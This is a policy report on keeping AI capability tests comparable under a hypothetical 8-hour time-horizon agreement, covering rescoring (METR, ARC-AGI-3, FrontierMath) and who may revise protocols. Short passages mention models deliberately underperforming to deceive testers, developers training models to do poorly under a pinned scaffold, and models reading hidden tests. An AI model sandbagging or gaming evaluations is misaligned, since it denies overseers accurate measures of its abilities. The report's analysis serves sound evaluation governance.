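To show why the environment has to stay fixed, Zhu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on three web-search questions, once with saved pages and once on the live web. One question asked for the richest billionaire, as of April 2025, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. With the saved pages, the model correctly named Zhang Yiming. On the live web, it found an outdated summary and named Zhong Shanshan. It also failed the other two questions on the live web, in one case because the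 only site with the answer blocked it. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the results do not show how often such failures happen.

The specification would come out in numbered releases, and every score would be labeled with its release number. Scores from different releases would not be directly compared. Proposed revisions would have to address documented faults in the tests, and anyone could comment on them.

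Zhu and colleagues answer six objections:

- Ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks are enough. They reply that such tests do not show how a model acts over many steps or recovers from mistakes.
- A common scaffold would slow innovation. They reply that it would apply only to comparisons of models, not to products.
- Existing work has already solved the problem. They credit Kapoor and colleagues with showing that one scaffold can serve several benchmarks, but note that most benchmarks still come with their own.
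- Testers should use products such as Claude Code or Codex. They reply that a company tunes its product for its own models, so a competitor's model would be at a disadvantage.
- Shared standards for connecting tools are sufficient. They reply that these leave prompts, memory and planning open.
- Fixed environments are unrealistic. They accept this and compare the test to a written exam, which a candidate who would do well in practice is unlikely to fail.

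The last reply can't be relied on for an old protocol. GPT-6 Astra did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard harness than with settings available to any customer. Zhu and colleagues also claim that scores from different scaffolds would be directly comparable if the scaffolds called the model, handled tools and stored the history in the same way. Starace's results make this doubtful, because scaffolds can also differ in how they plan, and making a model plan first changed some scores considerably.

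Revising the protocol can change which models the 8-hour threshold restricts, so the version record should include the threshold, and the parties have to confirm or change it at each revision.

### A specimen version record

The record below is for an invented version 2-B of the protocol for the 8-hour agreement. It follows Inspect Evals' labeling, so any change that could affect a score raises the number. A separate run record for each test lists the model's dated name, the test date, the tokens used and the result.

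| Part | Version 2-B |
|---|---|
| Changes from 1-A | Token budget raised from 8 million to 32 million (number); new required field in the results file (letter) |
| Threshold | 50% time horizon of 8 hours or more, using the central estimate; valid only for scores under version 2 |
| Model access | Dated snapshot through the developer's own API; named interface and version; no fallback models |
| Model settings | Two highest levels of reasoning effort, with the better score counting; developer's default randomness; longest reply the API allows |
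| Memory | Private reasoning kept between calls; compaction at 80% of the model's limit |
| Scaffold | ReAct, by code revision; exact prompts, including the message to a stalled model; rules for repairing malformed tool requests, retrying and stopping |
| Tools | Command line and text editor, by version; saved web pages only |
| Budget | 32 million tokens per attempt, counting text read and written; 48 hours; no limit on steps |
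| Computer | 8 processors and 32 GB of memory; container identified by digest |
| Testing software | Inspect and every other package, by version; full logging of requests and replies |
| Tasks | 180 tasks, by digest of the task files; fixed list of human completion times; 6 attempts per task |
| Grading | Test programs, by code revision; for 10 written tasks, an open-weight judge model stored with the protocol |
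| Cheating and errors | Attempt counts as a failure if the model reads hidden tests; new attempt after a fault in the API or computer |
| Calculation | Program for fitting the curve and calculating the 95% interval, by code revision |
| Archive | Code, containers, tasks, web pages and judge model for versions 1-A and 2-B, with a copy held by each party |

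## How are past results rescored when the protocol changes?

To compare scores across a comparability break, testers have to rescore the older models, and the work involved depends on what changed. If only the statistics changed, they can recalculate the scores from stored results. For a new grading rule, they also need the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. If the scaffold changed or the token budget increased, they have to run the model again, because a transcript can't show what the model would have done under other conditions. If they can no longer run the model, they have to estimate its new score from models or tasks that both versions of the protocol share, or mark the old score as not comparable.

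### A corrected curve fit

In March 2026 METR corrected the program that turns successes and failures into time horizons. Until then the program had penalized steep curves, so in effect it chose each model's horizon h and steepness β to maximize

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results, and C determines how much the fit counts relative to the penalty. METR raised C from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

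The penalty had made the curves slightly too shallow, which raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Suppose a strong model's curve passes through 80% success on 2-hour tasks. Its horizon, the task length at which the curve reaches 50%, is 8 hours with β = 1 but about 9 hours 20 minutes with β = 0.9, because the curve falls more slowly. For a weak model that succeeds at 20% of 2-hour tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from 30 minutes to about 26.

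METR made the correction without new runs. It lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. Under the hypothetical 8-hour agreement, a model corrected by 20% would drop from 9.5 hours to 7.6, below the threshold, without being retested.

Stored results make such corrections cheap, but they also let people calculate many different horizons for the same model. METR's corrected method gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR tried several alternatives:

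- Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.
- Adjusting for errors in the human completion times gives 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers this adjustment very uncertain.
- Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success gives about 9 hours. The horizon falls even though the model gets more credit, because the curve no longer has to be shallow to allow for a few failures on very easy tasks.

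Two of these figures are below 8 hours. The parties need to settle on a calculation before they see the results, because otherwise their choice of calculation could decide whether the model is restricted.

METR also tested how well each method predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The best method used a single steepness for all models. METR currently fits each model separately, so testing a new model doesn't change the others' horizons. If an agreement adopted a shared steepness, every new model would slightly change every old score, unless the parties fixed the steepness at each revision.

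### ARC Prize's new human baseline

ARC Prize changed the scoring rule for ARC-AGI-3 in April 2026, soon after the benchmark's release. Each level is scored with the formula (h/a)², where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. The baseline had been the second-best human player's number of actions on that level. ARC Prize replaced it with the median player's and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%.

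ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for changing the scoring. First, in at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest route before the player could know it, so the second-best result partly reflected luck. Second, under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%.

The new baseline can change the score for a single level substantially. If the second-best player took 10 actions, the median player 15 and the model 30, the model's score for the level rises from 11% to 25%. ARC Prize could make the change without finding new people to play the games because it had kept the action counts of all the players who finished each level, not just the second-best result.

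The table compares the release scores reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* with those in the April edition of *ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Opus 4.6 moved from third place to first, but this means little because the scores are so low. In a five-level game, a model that matches the baseline on the first level and gets no further adds about 0.12 points to its total, so one or two easy levels could account for any of the changes.

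The fall in GPT-5.4's score is harder to explain, because both changes to the rule can only raise a score or leave it unchanged. Rounding doesn't explain it, since 0.26% would round up. ARC Prize may have run the model again or changed some of the games. The *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 of the 25 public games on the same day as the new scoring rule, but these scores come from the semi-private games, which the changelog doesn't cover. When testers change the rule and the tasks together, they should first apply the new rule to the old attempts and publish the result. Any remaining difference then comes from the tasks or from new runs.

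The April edition of *ARC-AGI-3* also gives two different caps on a level's score. The text sets the cap at 115%, but the formula squares 1.15, which allows 132%. Two testers rescoring the same attempts could therefore get different totals for a model that plays very efficiently on some levels and poorly on others.

### FrontierMath's corrected problems

In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI said it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of advanced mathematics, and assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative. In May 2026, it posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

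Epoch AI released a second version in June, after people had checked the flagged problems. It corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

How much work a correction requires depends on the error. Models submit each answer as a short computer program. If only the answer key was wrong, testers can run the stored program and compare its output with the corrected answer. If the question was wrong, they have to run the model again, because its old answer was to a different question. If a problem is removed, they only have to recalculate the average.

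Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 original problems in the three easier tiers. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores then rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar. A wrong answer key lowers strong models' scores more than weak models', because a model that can't solve the problem fails under either key. If all 128 errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored no more than 57%, and a restriction triggered by a score of 60% would never have taken effect. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected set.

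Epoch AI announced that it had added FrontierMath v2 scores for "a selection of notable models" and that others would follow, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch AI also kept the first version available, so readers can still look up scores that have not been replaced.

Stored transcripts allow other kinds of regrading too. If the parties tightened the rule on cheating, testers could search the old attempts for exploits they had previously accepted. But most developers of commercial models don't reveal the models' full reasoning, so a transcript may show what the model did but not whether its reasoning mentioned exploiting a fault.

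### Running the models again

If transcripts record how many tokens the model had used at each point, testers can rescore old runs for a smaller token budget by counting every attempt still unfinished at the new limit as a failure. METR did this when it tested Claude Code. The resulting score may be slightly too low, because a model told of the smaller budget might have finished in fewer tokens. Testers can't use this method when the budget increases, which is the more likely change.

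When new runs are necessary, testers can rerun older models under the new version or test new models under the old one. The MLE-bench example from Inspect Evals includes both options. Only rerunning the older models shows whether they cross the threshold with current techniques.

METR's Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, is an unusually well-documented example. METR increased its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks, because some were confusing, easy to cheat on, or scored incorrectly. For 13 of those, it changed only the estimate of how long a human would take, which by itself doesn't require running the models again. METR also moved all testing from Vivaria, software it had built in 2023, to Inspect.

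One purpose of the change was to measure strong models more precisely. The new suite has 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or more, up from 14. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But the human times for the long tasks became less certain. METR had timed people on 6 of the 14 long tasks in the old suite but only 5 of the 31 in the new one, and estimated the rest.

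METR had published horizons for 33 models under the old version, and re-estimated 14 of them. It left out some models because they were no longer publicly available, and others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because they would have needed major changes to the scaffold. The rest had been far from the best when they were released, so new results would hardly have affected the trend. An agreement would need different priorities, because a model far from the best can still be close to a threshold, and the parties would want to rerun models that people still use.

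The table shows seven of the re-estimated models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] | +55% |
| o3 | 94 [48–165] | 121 [74–201] | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 [44–144] | 101 [58–170] | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 [28–94] | 60 [32–106] | +7% |
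| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 [4.0–16.1] | 3.6 [1.6–7.5] | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 [2.5–10.3] | 3.5 [1.6–6.9] | −35% |

METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is an exception, since its new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower limit of 4.0 minutes.

Progress now looked faster because older models' scores fell and newer models' scores rose. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, though the old and new calculations used slightly different sets of models. METR had no strict rule for selecting the new tasks, so it believes they probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones and that the new suite therefore measures a slightly different quantity. It considered the better suite worth the change.

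METR had no new horizon estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combined the old ones with new results for later models when it recalculated the trend since 2019. The doubling time was about 196 days under both versions of the protocol. But this assumes that the new version would give those three models the same estimates as the old one, although the estimates for both GPT-4 models fell sharply. If the three earliest models' estimates had also halved, the same period would contain one more doubling, and the doubling time would be roughly 180 days. Their estimates might have changed less than GPT-4's, because they depend on very short tasks and METR added none of those.

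### Was it the tasks or the software?

METR attributes most of the changes in individual scores to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. To measure the effect of the new testing software, it used both Vivaria and Inspect to run five models on the old tasks and three of those models on the new tasks. The table gives the horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | Ratio on old tasks | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
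|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 0.65 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 1.05 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 0.83 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | 1.34 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 0.93 | | |

The results for o3 support METR's explanation. Changing only the tasks, while still using the old Vivaria software, raised its horizon from 94 minutes to 116, and then changing the software added only 3 more. The new software also can't have caused the 35% fall in the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, because METR ran that model on the new tasks with Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew it.

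METR may be right about most models but wrong about GPT-4o. On the old tasks, changing the software lowered GPT-4o's time horizon by about a third, as much as changing the tasks did on Vivaria.

METR also compared each model's success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old tasks with Vivaria than with Inspect, which METR took as reasonable evidence that the scaffold and prompts used with Vivaria had suited them slightly better. Inspect is newer and much more widely used, so the parties can't assume that a modern protocol will always give higher scores. Averaged across models, success was higher with Vivaria on 51 tasks and with Inspect on 31. Only three tasks showed a significant difference, though with five models per task only a large difference would have been detectable.

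Multiplying every old horizon by the geometric mean of the five ratios, about 0.94, could be far off for an individual model. A model that scored 7 hours with Vivaria would get about 6.5 hours with Inspect by this method, but 4.6 hours if it behaved like GPT-4o, or 9.4 hours, which is over the threshold, if it behaved like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the spread is surely random, but the parties can't tell which part applies to a model they haven't rerun.

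Five models give only a rough estimate of the ratio for a sixth. If the logarithms of their ratios are a sample from a normal distribution, a rough calculation gives a 95% probability that the sixth ratio lies between about 0.41 and 2.1, so the 7-hour model could have a new horizon anywhere from about 3 to 15 hours.

### Linking through shared models

Multiplying by an average ratio is a simple form of linking. Countries do something similar when they change how they estimate greenhouse gas emissions. The 2006 guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, call this the overlap method. A country estimates its emissions for the same years with both the old and new methods, then multiplies its earlier estimates by the average ratio of new to old. The guidelines require at least one year of overlap and recommend more. They advise against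 the method when the old and new estimates show inconsistent trends.

Testers can link scores from two versions of an AI test through models they have run under both, just as overlapping years can link two versions of a data series. METR's January results show that the ratio between old and new scores can differ from model to model. GPT-5's time horizon under the new version was 1.55 times its old one. Applying that ratio to the November 2023 version of GPT-4 would have given an estimate of 13 minutes, but METR measured 3.6 minutes under the new version.

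A ratio that varies with the model's strength would work better here, since the weakest models' scores fell and the stronger models' scores rose. Testers could fit a line to the scores of models run under both versions and use it to estimate other models' new scores. The line would be reliable only within the range of strength those models cover. That range is likely to miss the models testers most need to rescore, which are old ones they can no longer run, because the models they can run under both versions are mostly recent. The parties could reduce this problem by running a few models of every strength under each new version before the developers withdraw them.

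Reasoning settings can also change the ratio. In results that ARC Prize published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 1.6 times as high with its provider's adapter as under the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, and 5.6 times as high at low effort. Part of the difference arises because a score can't exceed 100%, which is also a reason not to multiply percentage scores by a ratio. A model that scored 70% under the Standard harness would get an impossible 112% from the ratio at maximum effort.

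### Linking through shared tasks

If no model can run under both versions, tasks that appear in both may still link the scores. Exam boards use shared questions this way when they replace a test, a procedure called test equating. Suppose last year's candidates took one paper and this year's took another, with 20 questions in common. Results on the common questions show how much stronger one group is, so the boards can separate that from the difference in difficulty between the papers. The shared questions should resemble the whole test in content and difficulty, and the score conversion should be similar for different groups of candidates.

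By METR's counts, 115 of its 170 old tasks kept the same definition in the new suite. Testers could recalculate a withdrawn model's horizon from its stored results on those tasks alone, then adjust it using models tested on the full new suite. If one of those models had a horizon of 100 minutes on the shared tasks and 120 minutes on the whole suite, they might raise the withdrawn model's horizon by 20%.

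Linking old and new results through shared tasks fails if the parties have also changed the scaffold, because a newer model's result on a shared task reflects the new scaffold while the withdrawn model's result reflects the old one. Shared tasks can also leak into newer models' training data, making those models appear stronger than they are. The link is weakest for long tasks, because the old suite had only 14 tasks of 8 hours or more. The result for a model close to an 8-hour threshold depends on those tasks.

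Both kinds of link assume that the change affects the missing model the same way it affects the models testers can still observe. New scaffolds often break this assumption. OpenAI found that retained reasoning and compaction helped GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, but an older model that wrote no private reasoning would have had none to retain. A link based on newer models would raise the older model's score for an improvement it couldn't have made.

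### Scores that stay on the old scale

When no link between old and new scores is good enough, the old score should remain visible with its version and a note that it isn't comparable to new ones. METR keeps the old and new time horizons as separate series on its website and publishes the data and analysis code.

Whether the missing score matters depends on why testers can't run the model. If every copy is gone, the model poses no further risk, and its score is only of historical interest. If the developer has closed public access but still uses the model internally, testers need a new score, and asking the developer to let them run the model is much better than relying on a link. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough computers can run the model again.

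Models with public weights are also useful for linking scores across versions, because no company can withdraw them. METR has published time horizons for several, including gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. The parties could run a fixed group of these models under every version of the protocol. The link would be less reliable for leading commercial models, which may be stronger and may depend on features that only their developers' interfaces offer.

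### What to keep for later rescoring

Nobody can know in advance which part of a protocol will turn out to be wrong. Epoch AI expected errors in no more than 10% of its problems and found them in 42%. The parties therefore have to keep more than they expect to need:

- **Individual results.** METR could correct its curve because it had the result of every attempt, and ARC Prize could change its baseline because it had every player's action count. Averages would not have been enough for either. The archive should include each person's completion time on each task.
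- **Transcripts and final states.** Testers need the model's full replies, the actions and their outputs, with the number of tokens used at each step. A grader that checks files needs the files as well. ARC Prize stores replays of its games and can show each action beside the model's reasoning, which let it review 160 attempts for ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.
- **Environments.** The games in ARC-AGI-3 respond to the same actions in the same way every time, so a short list of actions is enough to reproduce an attempt, provided ARC Prize has kept the version of the game in which it took place. Tasks that use the web need saved pages.
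- **The old protocol in working order.** METR could separate the effect of its new software from that of its new tasks only because it could still run Vivaria. The parties could check once a year that their stored protocol still works, by running an open-weight model on a few tasks and comparing the result with its earlier score.
- **Access to the model.** For a commercial model, this means the weights and the software that serves them, since the weights alone may not reproduce the settings of the original interface. A developer will be reluctant to hand these to a rival state. It could instead keep the dated snapshot available to testers for as long as anyone uses the model, and tell them well before it closes access, so that they can run the model under the latest version while it still exists.

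## Who may revise the protocol?

A stronger scaffold or a larger token budget can push a model over a threshold, so whoever controls revisions partly controls which models face restrictions. Benchmark maintainers decide on revisions alone, while the European Union and the parties to older treaties divide the decision among several bodies, so that one may propose a change, another decide on it, and a third block it or check the result.

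### Benchmark keepers

ARC Prize sets its own testing rules. François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the nonprofit in April 2024, and Greg Kamradt runs it as president. Anyone can suggest a change, as OpenAI did when it criticized the official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, but ARC Prize itself decided to add a second condition.

ARC Prize gets some of its money from AI companies. It names its donors and promises that they will have no influence over what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. Board members and staff must disclose any shares they hold in a company whose models they test, and any advisory role or past or pending job there. They then stay out of decisions about testing that company's models or publishing the results. This rule doesn't clearly cover a change of scaffold, which affects every company and may help one more than another. An agreement would need to extend the rule to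 protocol revisions.

Three academics, Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra, review the testing policy, including the scoring method and the security of the games, but not individual results. The policy doesn't say they can block a change. The published GPT-6 Astra runs cost $17,332 to $49,791 each, all above the policy's $10,000 cap. Because no outside reviewer checks individual runs, only ARC Prize and readers of its published costs can check whether a run exceeded the cap.

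METR also revises its own method. It chose the new tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 and corrected its curve fit without needing anyone's approval, and it publishes data and code so others can check the calculations. This works for a research group because anyone who dislikes the new method can ignore it, but a state whose companies face restrictions because of a score can't.

### A standard with no named scaffold

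The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter, and they revised it over several rounds with comments from developers, civil society and other experts.

Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", but the Code doesn't specify a particular scaffold. It defines elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" so that tests can accurately measure the full range a model is likely to reach. Propensities are a model's tendencies, and affordances are what its tools and surroundings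 let it do.

The techniques must minimize two risks. One is that testers fail to bring out what the model can do. The other is that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately doing badly. The appendix mentions adjusting the computing power available during the test, rate limits, scaffolds and tools, as well as further training and better prompts. It also sets two minimum requirements:

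- Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study.
- They must match the way people are expected to use the model, for example with an equivalent scaffold and tools. This includes products planned for the model and, where relevant, those that already use similar models.

ARC Prize's Standard harness would probably fail the second requirement for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's own products keep the private reasoning that the harness discards. Under the Code, a developer would have to correct this without waiting for anyone to approve a new version.

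The Code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best at a given time. If the Code required only best practice, developers could keep the standard low if they all kept using the same weak scaffold. The stricter wording suggests that a published technique can count as state of the art even if no developer has adopted it.

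Letting an outside tester choose any current scaffold also makes the results harder for a developer to manipulate. A developer that knows which scaffold the protocol pins could train a model to do poorly with it and well with others.

Two developers can both follow the Code and still produce scores that can't be compared. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* compares what eight developers reported about their elicitation with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several techniques. The institute found no mention of any techniques for models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

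Even the three that gave details tested in different ways. OpenAI reported whether GPT-5 solved cybersecurity challenges in any of 12 attempts, while Google DeepMind allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent attempts and a more than 99% chance in 50. OpenAI also said it used further training, scaffolds and prompts where relevant, but did not specify which tests each applied to.

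This comparison is weak evidence about current compliance because the models date from 2025, some of the companies had not signed the Code, and a developer may have done elicitation work that it didn't report.

### Who judges compliance in Europe

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that a developer complies with the AI Act. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, assesses compliance.

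The developer first chooses its elicitation methods and must be able to justify to the AI Office that they are good enough. Independent evaluators then usually test the model to the same standard. A developer can skip this outside testing in two cases. The first is when it searches early and finds no qualified evaluators, although it must then allow for the added uncertainty. The second is when the model is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier one that has passed a full assessment. One condition in the second case is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.

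A low score helps a developer qualify for the second exception, so the developer can gain from under-elicitation. The Code limits this incentive by requiring those benchmarks to meet its rules for model evaluations and by calling for a wide safety margin when results are uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that developers must also allow for under-elicitation in the margins they use to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

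The AI Office can run its own tests when the developer's information is insufficient or when investigating a serious risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must first consult a board of member-state representatives. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests, and a developer that refuses access can be fined. These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview.

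The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what that access can include. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, up to everything the developer's employees can use. It can also specify a minimum speed for the model's replies and make the developer turn off logs that would record the testers' work. With this access, testers could run a model in the developer's best internal scaffold and see how much worse it performs in the public scaffold.

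When it chooses experts, the Commission has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with developers in at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object that an expert isn't independent, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment. The regulation's chapter on evaluations doesn't specify a scaffold or token budget, so the Commission and its experts have to choose them for each case.

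The EU can work this way because developers who want to sell there must accept a common regulator. Rival states have no such regulator, and each could claim that its own elicitation was state of the art. A pinned protocol avoids that dispute until the next revision, but the parties still need a way to decide when and how to revise it.

### The Commission's power to change thresholds

Under the AI Act, a model counts as one of the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), though its developer can argue that it is an exception. *Article 51* of the Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's thresholds, and to add to its benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. The Commission can do this by delegated act, a legal change that doesn't require passing the whole law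 again.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* says the AI Office should consult scientists, industry, civil society and other experts about such changes. The Commission's *Article 97* also requires it to consult experts named by each member state before it adopts a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, then have a few months to object, and an objection from either stops the change. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts.

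Under the EU treaties, the Commission's decision to change the protocol stands unless the Council objects by a qualified majority or the Parliament objects by a majority of all its members. A single country therefore can't block a change.

The European Commission can also act on one model without changing the general rule. *Article 52* lets it designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, and update the criteria for doing so. The 8-hour agreement could include a similar power for a model that scores 6 hours under the protocol but clearly does better in ordinary use. The parties would need strict criteria for using this power, or they could find themselves arguing over individual models instead of the protocol.

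The power to revise doesn't guarantee a revision. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the computing threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but according to estimates, hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the law current on 27 July 2026. The Commission may have judged that a change wasn't yet necessary.

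Developers have a reason to ask for a revision when a computing threshold is outdated, because it covers too many models. But a developer close to the 8-hour threshold has a strong reason to keep an outdated scaffold, because it makes models look weaker than they are.

### Chemical weapons and the ozone layer

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes, including changes to its lists of controlled chemicals. After a state proposes a change, it is evaluated by the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention. The organisation's Executive Council, made up of some of the member states, then recommends that all members adopt or reject the change.

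Under Article 15 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, that recommendation stands unless a member state objects within 90 days. A single objection sends the proposal to the Conference, where all members can vote. The Conference seeks consensus on matters of substance but can decide by a two-thirds majority. One state can therefore force a debate but can't veto the change by itself, whereas a single vote against defeats an ordinary amendment to the convention.

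Member states used the simplified procedure after nerve-agent poisonings in Salisbury and Amesbury, England, in 2018. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States jointly proposed additions to Schedule 1, the list of chemicals under the strictest controls. The Executive Council recommended adoption in January 2019. A member state objected in time, so the proposal went to the Conference, according to the text of the decision in the Government of Canada's *Modification technique apportée à la partie A du tableau 1*. The Conference adopted it in November 2019, together with a separate Russian proposal. According to the OPCW's director-general, quoted in China Daily, these were the first changes to the lists since the convention took effect in 1997.

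The case shows that the procedure can work despite an objection, even on a subject that divided major powers. It provides less evidence about frequent revision, because states had not changed the lists in 22 years. States may also find it easier to agree on a banned chemical than on a scaffold that determines whether their leading company can release a product.

The Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties adjust the limits on chemicals already covered, based on assessments by expert panels (Article 2(9)). The parties must try to reach consensus, but they can vote as a last resort. To pass in a vote, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries that the protocol gives special terms and a majority of the other countries. It then binds every party, including those that voted against it.

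To add a new chemical, the parties have to adopt an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI agreement could similarly let the parties update the scaffold for an existing test by majority vote, but require them to ratify a threshold for a new kind of ability, such as cyberattack.

The table compares these arrangements. The row for the EU Code covers its elicitation standard, which can rise without anyone revising the text.

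| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can block | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Anyone, informally | ARC Prize | Nobody outside | Academic panel reviews the policy |
| METR | METR | METR | Nobody outside | Anyone, using the published data and code |
| EU Code | Each developer chooses its methods | AI Office judges whether they are enough | Does not apply | Outside evaluators and the AI Office |
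| AI Act thresholds | Commission, after consulting experts | Commission | Parliament or Council | Parliament and Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member state | All members by not objecting, or the Conference by vote | More than a third of those voting | Head of the OPCW and Executive Council |
| Montreal Protocol | Parties | Parties by vote | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group | Expert panels |

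### What developers and states stand to gain

A developer near the threshold could also propose changes that sound reasonable but lower its score, such as a smaller token budget to save money or a shorter time limit. Correcting errors can also bias the score. METR warned that reviewing only failed attempts can raise a score but never lower it. A developer near the threshold would instead prefer to review only successful attempts and remove any that show signs of cheating or a faulty task. The parties can guard against both biases by requiring every review to apply the same rules to successes and failures.

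Developers' interests also conflict with each other. Suppose company A's model scores 12 hours and already faces restrictions. Company B's model scores 6 hours under the current protocol and would score 9 with a newer scaffold. A would benefit from a revision that restricts its competitor, so it has a reason to find and report the better scaffold. But it might also propose a scaffold that suits B's model more than its own. The agreement can still use this rivalry by letting any developer submit a proposal, as long as someone independent runs the comparison and developers have no vote.

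A state that hosts a leading developer may also want a lenient test for its own models and a strict one for foreign models. The choice of scaffold can have this effect, because scaffolds suit some companies' models better than others'. A state with no leading developer loses little from a strict test. The keeper of the protocol may resist revision because a new version can interrupt a long series of comparable results and expose earlier mistakes.

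These predictions are based on incentives. No such agreement is in force, and OpenAI's challenge shows only what a developer does when it benefits from a higher score.

### How many states can stop a revision?

Suppose nine states join the 8-hour agreement, and two of them host developers whose models score just under the threshold. A proposed scaffold would raise those models' scores above 8 hours. The table shows how many states must vote against the change to block it if all nine vote.

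| Rule | States needed to stop the change | Result if nobody objects or calls a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 1 | Old protocol stays |
| Two-thirds majority | 4 | Old protocol stays |
| Two-thirds majority, with a majority of host states and of other states | 1 host state, or any 4 states | Old protocol stays |
| Technical body proposes; one objection leads to a two-thirds vote | 1 to force a vote, 4 to stop the change | Change takes effect |
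| Technical body proposes; change stands unless a majority objects | 5 | Change takes effect |
| Technical body decides alone | States cannot stop it | Change takes effect |

### Consensus

If revisions require consensus, either host state can keep the old scaffold by withholding its agreement, without having to show that the new one is worse. It can keep asking for more evidence, and the request will often sound reasonable because comparisons of scaffolds are often imprecise.

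Consensus makes the agreement easier to join, because no state has to accept a test it rejected. The parties could reduce the benefit of delaying a new version by lowering the cut-off for restrictions as the protocol ages. A host state would then have a strong reason to agree to a new version before more of its models were restricted.

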